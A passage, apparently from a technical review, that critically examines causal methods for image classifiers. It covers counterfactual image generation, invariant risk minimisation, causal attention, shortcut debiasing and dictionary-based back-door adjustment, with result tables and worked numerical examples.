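The generator is BigGAN, which draws a picture G(h₀, y) from a random vector h₀ and a class y. An earlier method, GANSpace, finds the directions along which the generator's intermediate features vary most. Moving along some of these directions shifts the camera, which changes the viewpoint or the apparent size of the object, and moving along others changes the scene. The same direction has a similar effect on different classes. Mao and colleagues make each training image as follows:

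1. Choose a class y and a random vector h₀.
2. Choose one of the 60 leading directions, rⱼ, and draw a step size s′ uniformly from a fixed range.
3. Change the features hᵢ of layer i to hᵢ* = hᵢ + σs′rⱼ − μ, where σ is the spread along that direction and μ is an offset.
4. Use regression to find the input h₀* that matches the changed features, and generate x* = G(h₀*, y).

Because every class receives the same directions and step sizes, the edit carries no information about the class. The edited picture keeps the label y, so the method relies on the generator to keep the object recognisable.

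The edited images join the real ones in the training loss:

L = L(photographs) + λ₁L(edited images) + λ₂L(restyled photographs).

The last term uses style transfer to give real photographs the look of the edited images. Mao and colleagues first tried to find each photograph's input vector and edit that, but the generator could not reproduce the photographs well enough. The original photographs stay in the training set along with their confounding, so the method can only weaken the link between context and class.

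A theorem is supposed to justify this partial removal. If the confounder is unobserved, we know only that P(y | do(x)) lies between P(x, y) and P(x, y) + 1 − P(x). After an intervention z, the theorem gives an interval of width 1 − P(x | z), so Mao and colleagues choose the settings that make P(x | z) largest. For whole images the interval is almost uninformative, because any particular image is very improbable. Their best setting has log P(x | z) = −5.162. If the logarithm is natural, P(x | z) is about 0.006, and the interval still covers more than 99% of the range from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose with P(x | z), but this may only be because generated images are more useful for training when they resemble real ones.

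The main test was ObjectNet, a set of photographs that breaks the usual links between objects, backgrounds and viewpoints. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a small network (ResNet-18) and a large one (ResNet-152). Standard augmentation means random crops and flips, and extra augmentation adds rotation and colour changes.

| Training images | Small, standard | Small, extra | Large, standard | Large, extra |
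|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 20.48 | 24.42 | 30.00 | 37.43 |
| With unsteered BigGAN images | 20.63 | 23.72 | 33.17 | 36.37 |
| With steered images | 22.07 | 25.71 | 34.47 | 39.21 |
| With steered images and restyled photographs | 22.34 | 27.03 | 34.69 | 39.38 |

Mao and colleagues report a gain of over 9 points, from the published baseline of 30.00% to 39.38%, but most of it comes from the extra augmentation. With equal augmentation the gain is about 2 points, and even that comparison favors their method, because the large networks in the lower rows had 40 more passes through the data than the one in the first row. The small networks, which all had 90 passes, gained 1.9 and 2.6 points.

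Unsteered images helped the small network only a little, so steering seems to matter. In a further experiment, a network trained only on generated images and tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored 45.06% with steering and 39.07% without. Drawing the random vectors from a wider range, still without steering, raised the score to 42.65%, so greater variety alone produced more than half of the improvement that steering did.

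The method also reduced errors on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged pictures. On a scale where an older network, AlexNet, scores 100, the small network's error fell from 87.16 to 74.68 overall, and from 85.5 to 59.8 on pixelated pictures. Ignoring viewpoint and background gives a network no obvious advantage on pixelated pictures, so some of the benefit probably has little to do with confounding.

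An experiment with digits is easier to interpret because the experimenters created the confounder. In training, each digit had one of two background colours that depended on its class. An ordinary classifier scored 99.45% when the test colours followed the same rule and 8.26% when they did not. Training on unsteered images from a variational autoencoder raised the 8.26% to only 11.26%, because the autoencoder reproduced the training colours. Steering the autoencoder produced new colours and raised the score to 29.62%, which is well above chance but still low.

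### Composing shape, texture and background

Steering can only change what the generator happens to have separated. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, build the separation into the model. One network draws a mask m, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. A second draws the object's texture f and a third draws the background b. A fixed formula combines them pixel by pixel:

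x = m·f + (1 − m)·b.

For ImageNet, all three networks start as copies of BigGAN. They receive the same noise and class label, and are trained so that their combined image matches the one an unaltered BigGAN generates from those inputs. An additional loss pushes the mask values towards 0 and 1, and another makes the texture network fill the whole frame with patches of the object. A third penalises the background network whenever a detector finds a prominent object, so the object shrinks in its images during training and finally disappears.

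Afterwards each network can receive its own label, which allows an ostrich shape with strawberry texture on a diving background. With 1,000 classes, the three labels can be combined in a billion ways. Mixing labels like this gets around a failure of positivity. If every 0 in the training data is red, an ordinary variational autoencoder cannot generate a green 0. The formula can, because it relies on the assumption that any shape can go with any colour, which takes the place of the missing data.

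Sauer and Geiger trained a classifier to ignore colour and background by having it predict the label given to the shape network. They tested it on digits whose colours or textures almost always matched the class in training but were random in the test. Two groups repeated these experiments: Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Counterfactual Generative Networks”*, and Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

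| Experiment | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauer and Geiger, original images only | 35.9 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Sauer and Geiger, with generated images | 95.1 | 89.0 | 85.7 |
| Bagad and colleagues, with generated images | 95.9 | 85.5 | 62.8 |
| Ankit and colleagues, published generators | 97.0 | 92.3 | 88.4 |
| Ankit and colleagues, retrained generators | 69.0 | 88.5 | 72.9 |

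Generated images helped in every case, but how much they helped depended on details. Bagad and colleagues reached 81.4% on the textured digits when they left out the original images. They ran most experiments only once. Ankit and colleagues suspect that the published results came from training settings other than the published ones.

The effect is smaller on photographs. Sauer and Geiger used a test that places objects on backgrounds that are either typical of their class or random. Ordinary training gave 86.2% accuracy on typical backgrounds and 78.9% on random ones, a gap of 7.3 points. Adding generated images gave 83.4% and 80.1%, a gap of 3.3 points. The gap shrank by 4 points, but 2.8 of those came from lower accuracy on typical backgrounds and only 1.2 from higher accuracy on random ones.

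Both replications lacked the resources to use the full ImageNet, so they used a small version with about 35,000 training images. Ankit and colleagues found that test accuracy fell from 73.12% to 11.36% when they added generated images. Bagad and colleagues reported 56.2% with the same small dataset, so the drop may be due to how Ankit and colleagues trained their classifier.

*Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) points out that the fixed design does not suit images whose number of underlying factors is unknown. A survey, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), calls it computationally demanding. Sauer and Geiger reported 12 hours of training on a single graphics card, and Bagad and colleagues needed about 20 hours after they found the right settings. Sauer and Geiger themselves accept that the formula does not work for scenes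 with several objects or for medical images without a clear foreground.

### One predictor for every split

An alternative that needs no new images is to divide the existing ones by context and look for features that predict the class in the same way in each split. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the best-known method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), in 2019. It looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every split. Checking this exactly would mean training a new classifier for each split at every step, so in practice IRM adds a penalty:

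minimise Σₜ [Lₜ(1) + λ(dLₜ/dw)²], with the derivative taken at w = 1.

Here Lₜ(w) is the loss in split t after multiplying the classifier's scores by w. If the classifier is optimal in a split, rescaling its scores cannot lower the loss, so the derivative is zero.

Suppose that birds make up 90% of the pictures with sky in one split and 60% in another. A classifier that uses only the sky might give "bird" a probability of 0.75 in both. Its score, the log-odds, is then ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The derivative is the score times the difference between the predicted and actual shares, which is 1.10 × (0.75 − 0.90) ≈ −0.16 in the first split and 1.10 × (0.75 − 0.60) ≈ +0.16 in the second. Because these derivatives are not zero, the classifier is penalized. The penalty is zero for a feature that goes with birds 90% of the time in both splits, because a prediction of 0.90 matches the actual share in each.

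IRM can work when the splits differ in the right way. Sauer and Geiger first gave it two splits of the textured digits, in which texture matched the class 90% and 100% of the time. Its accuracy was 11.3%, barely above chance. With five splits, whose match rates were between 90% and 100%, accuracy rose to 76.8%. They note that researchers can seldom keep adding such splits outside a simulation.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, claim that training on splits is equivalent to back-door adjustment. They write

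P(Y | do(X)) = Σₜ P(Y | X, t) P(t),

where P(Y | X, t) is the prediction of a classifier trained in split t and each of the m splits has weight P(t) = 1/m. The formula resembles the adjustment formula, but the calculation is different. In the feather example, adjustment combined shares of 90% for sky and 50% for ground into 0.62, whereas equal weights would give 0.70. IRM does not average the shares at all: since no single prediction from the texture is right in both splits, a strong enough penalty makes the classifier give up the texture. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues concede that adding up the losses of the splits is just ordinary training, and that the penalty is needed to do the work of the sum. The two methods agree when the prediction is the same in every split, but then there is nothing to adjust for.

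### Fish in the sky and birds with spread wings

The first of Wang and colleagues' two warnings about splitting by context is that some splits may lack some classes, which violates positivity. For example, photographs of fish in the sky are hard to find, so a classifier trained on a sky split learns nothing about fish. The usual remedy is to merge contexts, such as water with ground and sky with grass, until every class appears in every split.

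The test used the animal photographs in NICO, which are labelled with both object and context. An existing method that trains on context splits performed about equally well with two to four splits, but its accuracy fell sharply when every context had its own split.

The second warning is that merging creates a new problem, over-adjustment. Birds in the sky spread their wings, so spread wings are common in the sky-and-grass split and rare in the other. Only a classifier trained on the first split would use them. The invariance penalty therefore removes spread wings along with the sky, even though they are valid evidence of a bird.

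Wang and colleagues explain the damage by treating the wings as a mediator M between image and label. They argue that an improper split replaces P(m | X) with P(m | X, s) in the adjustment formula, where s is the context. But the wings are visible in the image, so fixing the whole image X also fixes M, and the two probabilities are equal. The damage comes from requiring invariance, which is not part of back-door adjustment.

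Some of NICO's "contexts" describe the animal itself, such as "flying" for birds, "black", "brown" and "white" for bears, and "spotted" for cows. A method that removes everything that varies between these contexts may therefore remove part of what makes the animal recognisable.

### Learning the splits

The causal attention module (CaaM) of Wang and colleagues learns its own splits instead of relying on labels. Attention here means a set of weights between 0 and 1 that a network applies to its features. CaaM computes scores z for the features x and uses them twice:

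c = σ(z)·x
s = σ(−z)·x,

where σ is the logistic function. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), whatever one attention suppresses, the other keeps. The first should end up with the object and the second with the context. Training alternates between two steps:

- **Minimisation.** With the splits fixed, CaaM trains one classifier on c and s together, one on s alone, and one on c with an invariance penalty. In practice the penalty is on differences between classifiers trained on separate splits.
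- **Maximisation.** With the features fixed, CaaM reassigns images to splits so that the classifier on s violates invariance as much as possible. If s contains the background, this should produce splits in which the background predicts different classes.

The first splits come from an ordinary classifier, which presumably relies partly on context. After 5 to 20 rounds, CaaM predicts with c alone.

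For NICO, Wang and colleagues made the training contexts uneven and reserved three contexts per animal for testing. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, and its test pictures resemble its training pictures. ImageNet-A contains photographs that ordinary classifiers misclassify. The table gives accuracy in per cent for versions of ResNet-18. Mixup, which has no causal motivation, trains on blends of two pictures.

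| Method | NICO | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.61 | 95.00 | 33.67 |
| Ordinary attention | 42.46 | 94.81 | 34.31 |
| Mixup | 41.46 | 95.43 | 37.71 |
| IRM, splits given | 41.46 | 94.13 | 33.52 |
| CaaM, splits given | 45.77 | 95.52 | 35.60 |
| CaaM, splits learned | 46.62 | 96.19 | 38.55 |

CaaM did best in all three tests and did not lose accuracy on familiar pictures. IRM did worse than ordinary training in all three, even with splits based on NICO's context labels. Those splits were crude, though, because the experimenters just sorted the images by context and cut the list into equal parts. Mixup scored within a point of CaaM on ImageNet-A, so a good score on that test is weak evidence that a network has learned causes.

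Learning the splits seems to matter. Assigning images to splits at random in each round lowered accuracy on NICO from 46.62% to 43.38%. On ImageNet-9, CaaM placed 78.37% of its attention inside the box around the object, compared with 69.73% for ordinary attention. CaaM still failed on pictures with two bears, or with horses and people together.

### What invariance across learned splits proves

Wang and colleagues argue that the alternation converges on the causal features, because these are invariant in every split while context is not. But with arbitrary splits, causal features need not be invariant and context need not vary. For example, 100 training pictures might show spread wings, 90 of birds and 10 of bats. If one split receives 45 of the birds and the other receives the remaining birds and all the bats, spread wings indicate a bird 100% of the time in the first split and 82% in the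 second. The maximisation step uses the labels, so it could find such a division and make wings look unreliable. Only the second attention limits the search, and it prevents this only if it already excludes the wings.

The opposite error is also possible. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and no other animal does, grass predicts "cow" perfectly in every split, so it passes the test just as the cow's shape does.

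Invariance across learned splits therefore shows only that a rule held in those splits. To call the rule causal, a researcher needs a reason from outside the data to believe that the splits changed the context without changing the relation between object and label. Testing on contexts absent from training, as Wang and colleagues did with NICO, gives better evidence that a network is robust, but the network could still be accurate because it uses another background clue that the old and new contexts share.

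### Installing a shortcut and removing it

*Benign Shortcut for Debiasing* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2023) uses attribute labels on every training image to make face classifiers rely less on gender, age or ethnicity. Methods that try to erase gender from a network's features compete with the main task, because gender helps to predict the training labels. This method instead supplies gender in a form that is easy to remove later.

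The simple version attaches 100 extra numbers to the features of each training image, all zeros for one gender and all ones for the other. The network can then get gender from these numbers, which reduces the need to extract it from the face. At prediction time, every image gets the same vector, with 0.5 in every position. Overwriting the vector is a physical intervention on the network and does not require knowing the person's gender.

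Zhang and colleagues present this as back-door adjustment over the two vectors. Adjustment would average the predictions made with each vector, but they make one prediction from the average vector. Suppose the network's score is 3 with one vector and −1 with the other. The probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, which average 0.61. If the score depends linearly on the vector, the average vector gives a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73. Their method therefore only approximates the adjustment, though it does ensure that the added numbers cannot favour either gender.

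The simple version worked for one attribute in the CelebA face collection and failed for another. Accuracy in the table is measured on a test set with equal numbers of every combination of gender and attribute. The gender gap is the difference between men and women in how often the network predicts the attribute, averaged over people with and without it. All figures are percentages.

| Attribute | Training | Accuracy | Gender gap |
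|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | Ordinary | 78.77 | 40.82 |
| Blond hair | Fixed vectors | 91.53 | 10.09 |
| Blond hair | Learned vectors | 92.02 | 4.97 |
| "Attractive" | Ordinary | 76.72 | 26.24 |
| "Attractive" | Fixed vectors | 77.25 | 24.06 |
| "Attractive" | Learned vectors | 80.54 | 5.18 |

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues swapped the two vectors and recorded how much the predictions changed. The probability of the correct answer changed by an average of 0.26 for blond hair and 0.01 for "attractive". For "attractive", the network had not used the vector and had still inferred gender from the face.

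To fix this, they learn the vectors. After each ordinary training step, a second step compares the network's scores when it is given the true vector with its scores when it is given a random one. It then adjusts the vectors and the final classifier so that the true vector contributes more to the correct answer. This reduced the gap for "attractive" to 5.18 points, so the network evidently still gets some information about gender from the face, although Zhang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that it should learn this information only from the vector.

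In a test on UTKFace, another face collection, the network had to recognise gender without relying on ethnicity. The gap between ethnic groups fell from 15.70 to 0.96 points. An older method that trains a separate classifier for each group reduced it to 1.62, so a simpler approach may do nearly as well when group labels are available.

The shortcut method needs a training set with at least some blond men and dark-haired women, which is the positivity requirement again. If every woman in the training set were blond and every man dark-haired, the vector alone would predict hair colour perfectly, and nothing in training would push the network to use the hair itself. Fixing the vector at 0.5 would then remove the only information the network had learned to use.

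## Back-door adjustment from a fixed set of images

The shortcut method requires a gender label for every person in the training set. Most photograph collections have no record of the context that confounds objects and labels, and even listing its possible values may be hard. Several groups have built networks designed to adjust for such a context anyway, through a virtual intervention that uses only the existing images.

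The adjustment formula, P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c), sums over strata c, so the network needs a substitute for them when they are unknown. It would also have to make a separate prediction for each stratum.

### A list of vectors in place of strata

The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Build a confounder dictionary, a fixed list of vectors z₁, …, z_N that stands in for the strata. Each entry is usually the average feature or mask of one class, such as all chairs.
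2. Give each entry a weight P(zᵢ), either the frequency of the class or simply 1/N.
3. Combine the image feature x with each entry and compute a score for every label.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum, and average the probabilities over the entries.

With f for the function that computes the scores, the result is

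P(y | do(x)) = Σᵢ softmax(f(x, zᵢ)) P(zᵢ).

This looks like the formula that gave 0.62 for the feathered photographs, but the strata are different. "Sky" was a set of 300 photographs, so we could count how many of the textured ones had the label "bird". The dictionary entry for "chair" is only a vector and doesn't assign any photograph to a stratum, so there are no labels to count. The network has to learn what to predict when it combines a picture of a toilet with the average chair vector.

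Class averages are also an indirect record of the context. In *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, Wang and colleagues accept that the real confounders include unobserved colours, attributes and scene types. They treat objects as partly observed effects of these confounders, so a toaster and a refrigerator indicate a kitchen. Adjusting for an effect of a confounder generally removes only part of the confounding, because some kitchens have no toaster in view.

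### Averaging scores instead of probabilities

Most of these methods avoid a separate prediction for each entry by averaging the scores first and applying the softmax once. The justification is an approximation called the normalised weighted geometric mean.

For one image, let s_k(z) be the score of label k when the network uses entry z, and let S(z) be the sum of exp(s_j(z)) over all labels j. The probability of label k is then

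π_k(z) = exp(s_k(z)) / S(z).

The adjustment formula asks for the ordinary weighted average of π_k(z). Replace it with the weighted geometric mean, which raises each probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

G_k = Π_z π_k(z)^P(z) = exp(Σ_z P(z) s_k(z)) / Π_z S(z)^P(z).

The geometric means need not add up to 1, so we divide each by their sum. The denominator is the same for every label and cancels, which leaves

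G_k / Σ_j G_j = exp(E[s_k]) / Σ_j exp(E[s_j]) = softmax_k(E[s]).

The softmax of the averaged scores is therefore exactly the normalised geometric mean of the probabilities. The only approximation is using a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one.

Among the feathered photographs, the share labeled "bird" was 0.90 in the sky stratum and 0.50 on the ground. The corresponding scores are the log-odds, ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and 0. Averaging these scores with weights 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.66, which the softmax converts to a probability of 0.66. The correct probability is 0.62, so the error is 0.04, a fifth of the 0.20 that the adjustment was meant to correct.

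The approximation is exact if every stratum gives the same probabilities, but then there is nothing to adjust for. Otherwise the two means agree only by coincidence. For example, if two equally weighted strata have scores of 2 and −2, both means are 0.5.

A second shortcut averages the dictionary entries before the network computes any score. This is exact if the score is linear, f(x, z) = W₁x + W₂z, because the average score is then W₁x + W₂E[z]. *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) checks this step for three kinds of classifier. The step is exact for a linear classifier, and for one that picks the class with the nearest average feature by squared distance, which is equivalent to a linear one. The third kind, a cosine classifier, divides by the length of the combined feature. Yue and colleagues argue that the step is also exact here if both parts have length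 1. But the average of different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1, so the step is exact only if the classifier still divides by the original length.

### Surrounding objects as strata

Wang and colleagues wanted features that describe an object without also encoding its usual surroundings. Their network takes one labelled region of a picture, X, and predicts the class of that region and the class of another object in the same picture, Y. In their graph, the remaining objects Z affect both X and Y, and X affects Y. They consider the reverse arrow, from Y to X, equally meaningful, although an ordinary causal graph can contain only one of the two.

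The dictionary has 80 entries, one for each object class in MS-COCO. Each entry is the average feature of all regions of that class, taken from an object detector that was trained beforehand. The score is

W₁x + W₂ Σᵢ aᵢ P(zᵢ) zᵢ,

where P(zᵢ) is the frequency of class i and the aᵢ are attention weights that add up to 1. The network computes them by comparing each entry with the feature of region Y. For a sink and a dining table, the largest weights went to the toaster (0.75) and the refrigerator (0.11). For a bus and a person, the stop sign received 0.97. When the two objects had no obvious relation, the choices could be odd, such as a giraffe for a dog and a vase. Y is also the object whose class the network has to predict, so the attention weights may carry information about the answer.

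After training, the experimenters appended the new features to those of an existing detector and gave the combined features to other models. The table shows results for AoANet, a captioning model, and MCAN, a question-answering model. The caption score, CIDEr-D, measures agreement with human-written captions. The third column gives the percentage of captions that mention an object that is not in the picture.

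| Added features | Caption score | Captions with absent objects | Answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 126.0 | 12.6 | 67.1 |
| Trained on the region's own class | 128.0 | 9.5 | 67.2 |
| Also trained on surrounding classes, no adjustment | 128.6 | 10.4 | 67.4 |
| Adjustment with counted P(z), no attention | 128.9 | – | 67.2 |
| Adjustment with a random dictionary | 127.5 | – | 66.9 |
| Full method | 131.6 | 8.8 | 67.7 |

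The full method did best on every measure. The row without attention is the most informative because its weights are closest to those in the adjustment formula. Its caption score is only 0.3 above the score for features trained without adjustment, and its accuracy on questions is 0.2 points lower. (These rows come from separate experiments, but the full method's scores are identical in both, so the base models appear to be the same.) Nearly all of the benefit came with the attention weights. The random dictionary did worse than no adjustment, so the attention also needs meaningful dictionary entries.

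Wang and colleagues' automatic test for colliders hardly mattered. Without it, the caption score was 131.5 and the accuracy on questions did not change.

### Average masks as strata

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. Drawing the masks by hand takes about an hour and a half for a 500 × 500 pixel picture, so some researchers use only a list of the objects in each picture. They train a classifier on these lists, find the areas that contributed most to each answer, and expand these "seed areas" into provisional masks, called pseudo-masks. They then train a segmentation network on the pseudo-masks. If most horses in the training set have riders, the mask for "horse" may include part of the rider. The mask for "sofa" may include the floor, while the mask for "car" may cover only the wheels, since reflections make the windows look different in every setting.

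Zhang and colleagues developed Context Adjustment (CONTA) to correct the classifier at the start of this process. In their graph, described earlier, the context C is the confounder and M represents the context in a particular image. Because C is unobserved, they estimate it in rounds:

1. Train the classifier on the images, together with M from the previous round if there is one.
2. Produce pseudo-masks from the classifier.
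3. Train a segmentation network on the pseudo-masks, and use it to predict a mask for every training image.
4. Average the predicted masks of each class to obtain the dictionary entries c₁, …, c_n, and compute a new M for each image.

The last step uses

M = Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ P(cᵢ), with P(cᵢ) = 1/n,

where the αᵢ are attention weights that compare the image's own predicted mask with each class average. M is thus a blend of typical object shapes, and the blend differs from image to image. The next classifier receives it as an extra layer of its feature map.

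The main tests used PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset with 20 object classes and a background class. Scores are mean intersection over union (mean IoU) across classes, in per cent. The starting point is SEAM, an existing segmentation method.

| Version | Seed areas | Pseudo-masks | Final segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 55.1 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| SEAM with the segmentation mask appended | 55.0 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
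| CONTA, one round | 55.6 | 64.2 | 65.0 |
| CONTA, two rounds | 55.9 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| CONTA, three rounds | 56.2 | 65.4 | 66.1 |
| CONTA, four rounds | 56.1 | 64.8 | 65.5 |

Three rounds of CONTA raised the final score by 1.8 points. The same segmentation network scored 80.8 when trained on masks drawn by people. CONTA also improved three other methods, by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues chose the number of rounds partly by the scores in the last column, which could make the gain look larger than it is. On the separate test images, CONTA scored 66.7, compared with SEAM's published 65.7.

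The fourth round lowered the score. This does not fit well with Zhang and colleagues' claim that CONTA is guaranteed to converge because it is an expectation–maximisation algorithm, a standard method that alternates between estimating missing data and fitting a model. Expectation–maximisation guarantees only that the likelihood of the data does not fall, so the masks can still get worse. The guarantee also requires both steps to work on the same likelihood, whereas CONTA selects and expands areas by separate rules and trains a second network in between. A mistake in the masks can enter the class averages and return in the next round.

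In the row with the appended mask, the classifier received the image's own mask instead of M and did slightly worse than SEAM, so the benefit does not come simply from supplying a mask. But M, unlike that mask, contains the typical shapes of other classes. None of the reported ablations uses equal attention weights, which would have shown whether the benefit depends on fitting the blend to each image.

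### Pre-trained knowledge as strata

Few-shot learning trains a classifier for new classes from very few examples, often one or five per class. It relies on a network pre-trained on other classes from a large dataset. Yue and colleagues noticed that a stronger pre-trained network raised average accuracy but lowered it on test images that looked unlike the few examples. In one illustration, the example dogs stood mostly on yellow grass, and the classifier mistook lions on yellow grass for dogs.

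They attribute this to confounding by the pre-trained knowledge D. In their graph, D affects the image features X and a simpler representation C of those features, X affects C, and both X and C affect the label Y. The back-door path is X ← D → C → Y. They propose three ways to adjust for D:

- **By feature group.** Divide the features into n equal groups, for example 512 features into 8 groups of 64. Ignore features close to zero, make a prediction from each group, and average the predictions.
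- **By class.** Take the average feature x̄ᵢ of each of the m classes from pre-training, weight it by the pre-trained classifier's probability P(aᵢ | x) that the image belongs to that class, and append (1/m) Σᵢ P(aᵢ | x) x̄ᵢ to the image's features.
- **By both.** Append the class term, then divide the extended features into groups.

Averaging over feature groups needs no geometric-mean approximation, because the classifier really does make a prediction for each group.

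The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on a small pre-trained network, averaged over 2,000 tasks, each with five new classes from *mini*ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. The 95% intervals extend less than half a point in each direction.

| Adjustment | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.26 | 76.38 |
| By feature group | 57.37 | 76.84 |
| By class | 59.45 | 77.23 |
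| By both | 60.13 | 77.97 |

The combined version also helped with a larger pre-trained network, a second dataset, and five methods that learn from many practice tasks. When classifiers trained on *mini*ImageNet had to distinguish bird species, accuracy with one example rose from 42.25% to 45.14%. The evidence that the classifier relies more on the object is weaker, because a score for how well the most influential pixels match the box around the object rose only from 25.22% to 26.67% in the one-example tasks.

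These gains are real, but the method probably does not adjust for a confounder. A confounder has to vary, and every image in these tasks passes through the same pre-trained network, so D has only one value. The feature groups are parts of that value, and all eight are present in every image. In the feather example, by contrast, each photograph had either sky or ground behind its subject. Averaging predictions from several groups of features is also a common way to make a classifier less dependent on any one of them, and it could help for that reason alone.

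The yellow grass example illustrates sampling error rather than confounding. If five dogs happen to stand on yellow grass, this is a coincidence in a small sample, and more photographs chosen at random would remove it. Confounding is the part of a correlation that remains however many photographs we collect. Yue and colleagues argue that training on many examples approximates an intervention, because a network can no longer tell which example a feature came from. They point out that accuracy rises from 79% with five examples per class to 95% with 550, but a reduction in ordinary sampling error would also explain this rise. If the person choosing the photographs always chose dogs on yellow grass, 550 photographs would strengthen the association.

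### When the weights follow the image

The adjustment formula uses the same weights P(c) for every image. If the score is linear, W₁x + W₂E[z], then E[z] is a fixed average of the dictionary and W₂E[z] is a fixed number for each label. Most classifiers already have such a number, called a bias, which makes a label more or less likely for all images alike. Applying the formula literally therefore produces an ordinary classifier with another bias term. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, whose adjustment without attention scored about the same as no adjustment.

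Attention makes the context term differ between images, but the weights then begin to resemble P(c | x), which adjustment is supposed to replace with P(c). In the feather example, weights that follow the texture would give the sky 0.8 instead of 0.3 and raise the estimate from 0.62 back to the observed 0.82. The confounding would also return in full if attention recognised the background of each photograph perfectly. The network would then predict 0.90 for textured photographs with sky and 0.50 for those with ground, which again averages 0.82 over the 300 textured photographs.

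The derivation of CONTA contains a possible reply, although Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the objection. Their adjustment formula is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_c P(Y | X, M = f(X, c)) P(c).

M is a mediator and may depend on the image, just as P(y | x, c) in the ordinary formula depends on x. If we count the attention weight as part of M, so that f(X, cᵢ) = αᵢcᵢ, the weight P(c) outside M stays at 1/n for every image, which is consistent with the formula.

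This reply shows that the notation is consistent, but not that the network adjusts for anything. With P(c) = 1/n, the context term is (1/n) Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ. Conditioning on the image instead, with αᵢ as an estimate of P(cᵢ | X), would give Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ. The two differ only by the constant factor 1/n, which the next layer can cancel by multiplying its weights by n. Both descriptions therefore fit the same network, and no experiment on its predictions could distinguish them. The overlap is even clearer in the class adjustment of Yue and colleagues, where the weight is defined as the probability of a class given the image.

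### Training on the average

The timing of the averaging also affects what the network learns. For the feathered photographs, we found the share of "bird" labels within each stratum and then averaged the two shares. The three methods from 2020 instead compute the average during training and compare it with the observed labels. Training therefore doesn't require each stratum's part of the prediction to match the labels in that stratum.

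Consider a network that sees only whether the texture is present. It predicts a for the sky entry and b for the ground entry, and its output for a textured photograph is

p = 0.3a + 0.7b.

Training adjusts a and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Of the 300 textured photographs, 246 are labelled "bird", so the best value of p is 246/300 = 0.82. Even if a had the correct value of 0.90, b would be about 0.79 instead of 0.50. Although the weights are fixed at 0.3 and 0.7, as the adjustment formula requires, p is still the unadjusted probability.

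To obtain 0.62, the network must receive the sky entry with sky photographs and the ground entry with ground photographs during training. It would then learn a = 0.90 and b = 0.50, which we could average afterwards. The shortcut method for faces works in this order, using the average vector only at prediction time. This order also makes a linear score less of a problem. If the network receives each image's context during training, W₂ can account for the effect of the context, leaving W₁ with the effect of the image within a context. A constant context term at prediction time is then harmless.

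A dictionary cannot supply this information, because it does not show which stratum each image belongs to. Attention can estimate the stratum from the image, but the context term then depends only on the image, so the network gains no new information. With enough flexibility and data, any network trained in this way approaches P(Y | X), whatever its parts are called. Real networks have limited flexibility and data, so a summary of typical classes may still help them learn better features. That would explain the gains in captioning, segmentation and few-shot learning even if the method removes no confounding.

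### Front-door adjustment

When nobody can list the strata, there is a different formula that does not use them. Front-door adjustment, which also comes from Pearl, requires a recorded mediator M and three assumptions. All of X's effect on Y must pass through M, no back-door path from X to M may be open, and X must block every back-door path from M to Y. The formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

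The first factor is the effect of X on M, which needs no adjustment. The inner sum is the effect of M on Y, with back-door adjustment for X. Here x′ runs over all values of X, not only the x we are asking about.

Imagine that annotators first tick a box if they see feathers, then choose a label using only the tick and the background. Nobody records the background. In this invented collection, 30% of the photographs show the texture, and annotators tick the box for 90% of those and 10% of the others. Among ticked photographs, the share labelled "bird" is 0.9 with the texture and 0.6 without it. Among unticked ones, the shares are 0.5 and 0.2. The effect of the tick is then

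P(bird | do(tick)) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69
P(bird | do(no tick)) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29,

and the effect of the texture is

P(bird | do(texture)) = 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.29 = 0.65.

The observed share among textured photographs is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, so the unrecorded background accounts for 0.21 of it.

The calculation relies on demanding assumptions and would be wrong if the background also affected who ticks the box. The representation M in CONTA's graph does not qualify as a front-door mediator because context affects it directly and X also has an arrow to Y that bypasses M. C in the graph of Yue and colleagues fails to qualify for the same two reasons.

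Positivity is also a problem, because the formula needs labels for every combination of m and x′, such as ticked photographs without the texture. If a network calculates the feature M from the whole image, each image has exactly one value of M, and the other combinations never occur. A network can average learned features of other images to make up for the missing combinations, but if it weights them by attention to the current image, the earlier objection applies again.

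### Object hallucination in multimodal language models

Researchers have since applied the dictionary method to multimodal language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. These models sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture. For example, a model shown a bare dining table may mention chairs and a coffee cup. In *Causal-LLaVA*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace such errors to objects that often appear together in the training data.

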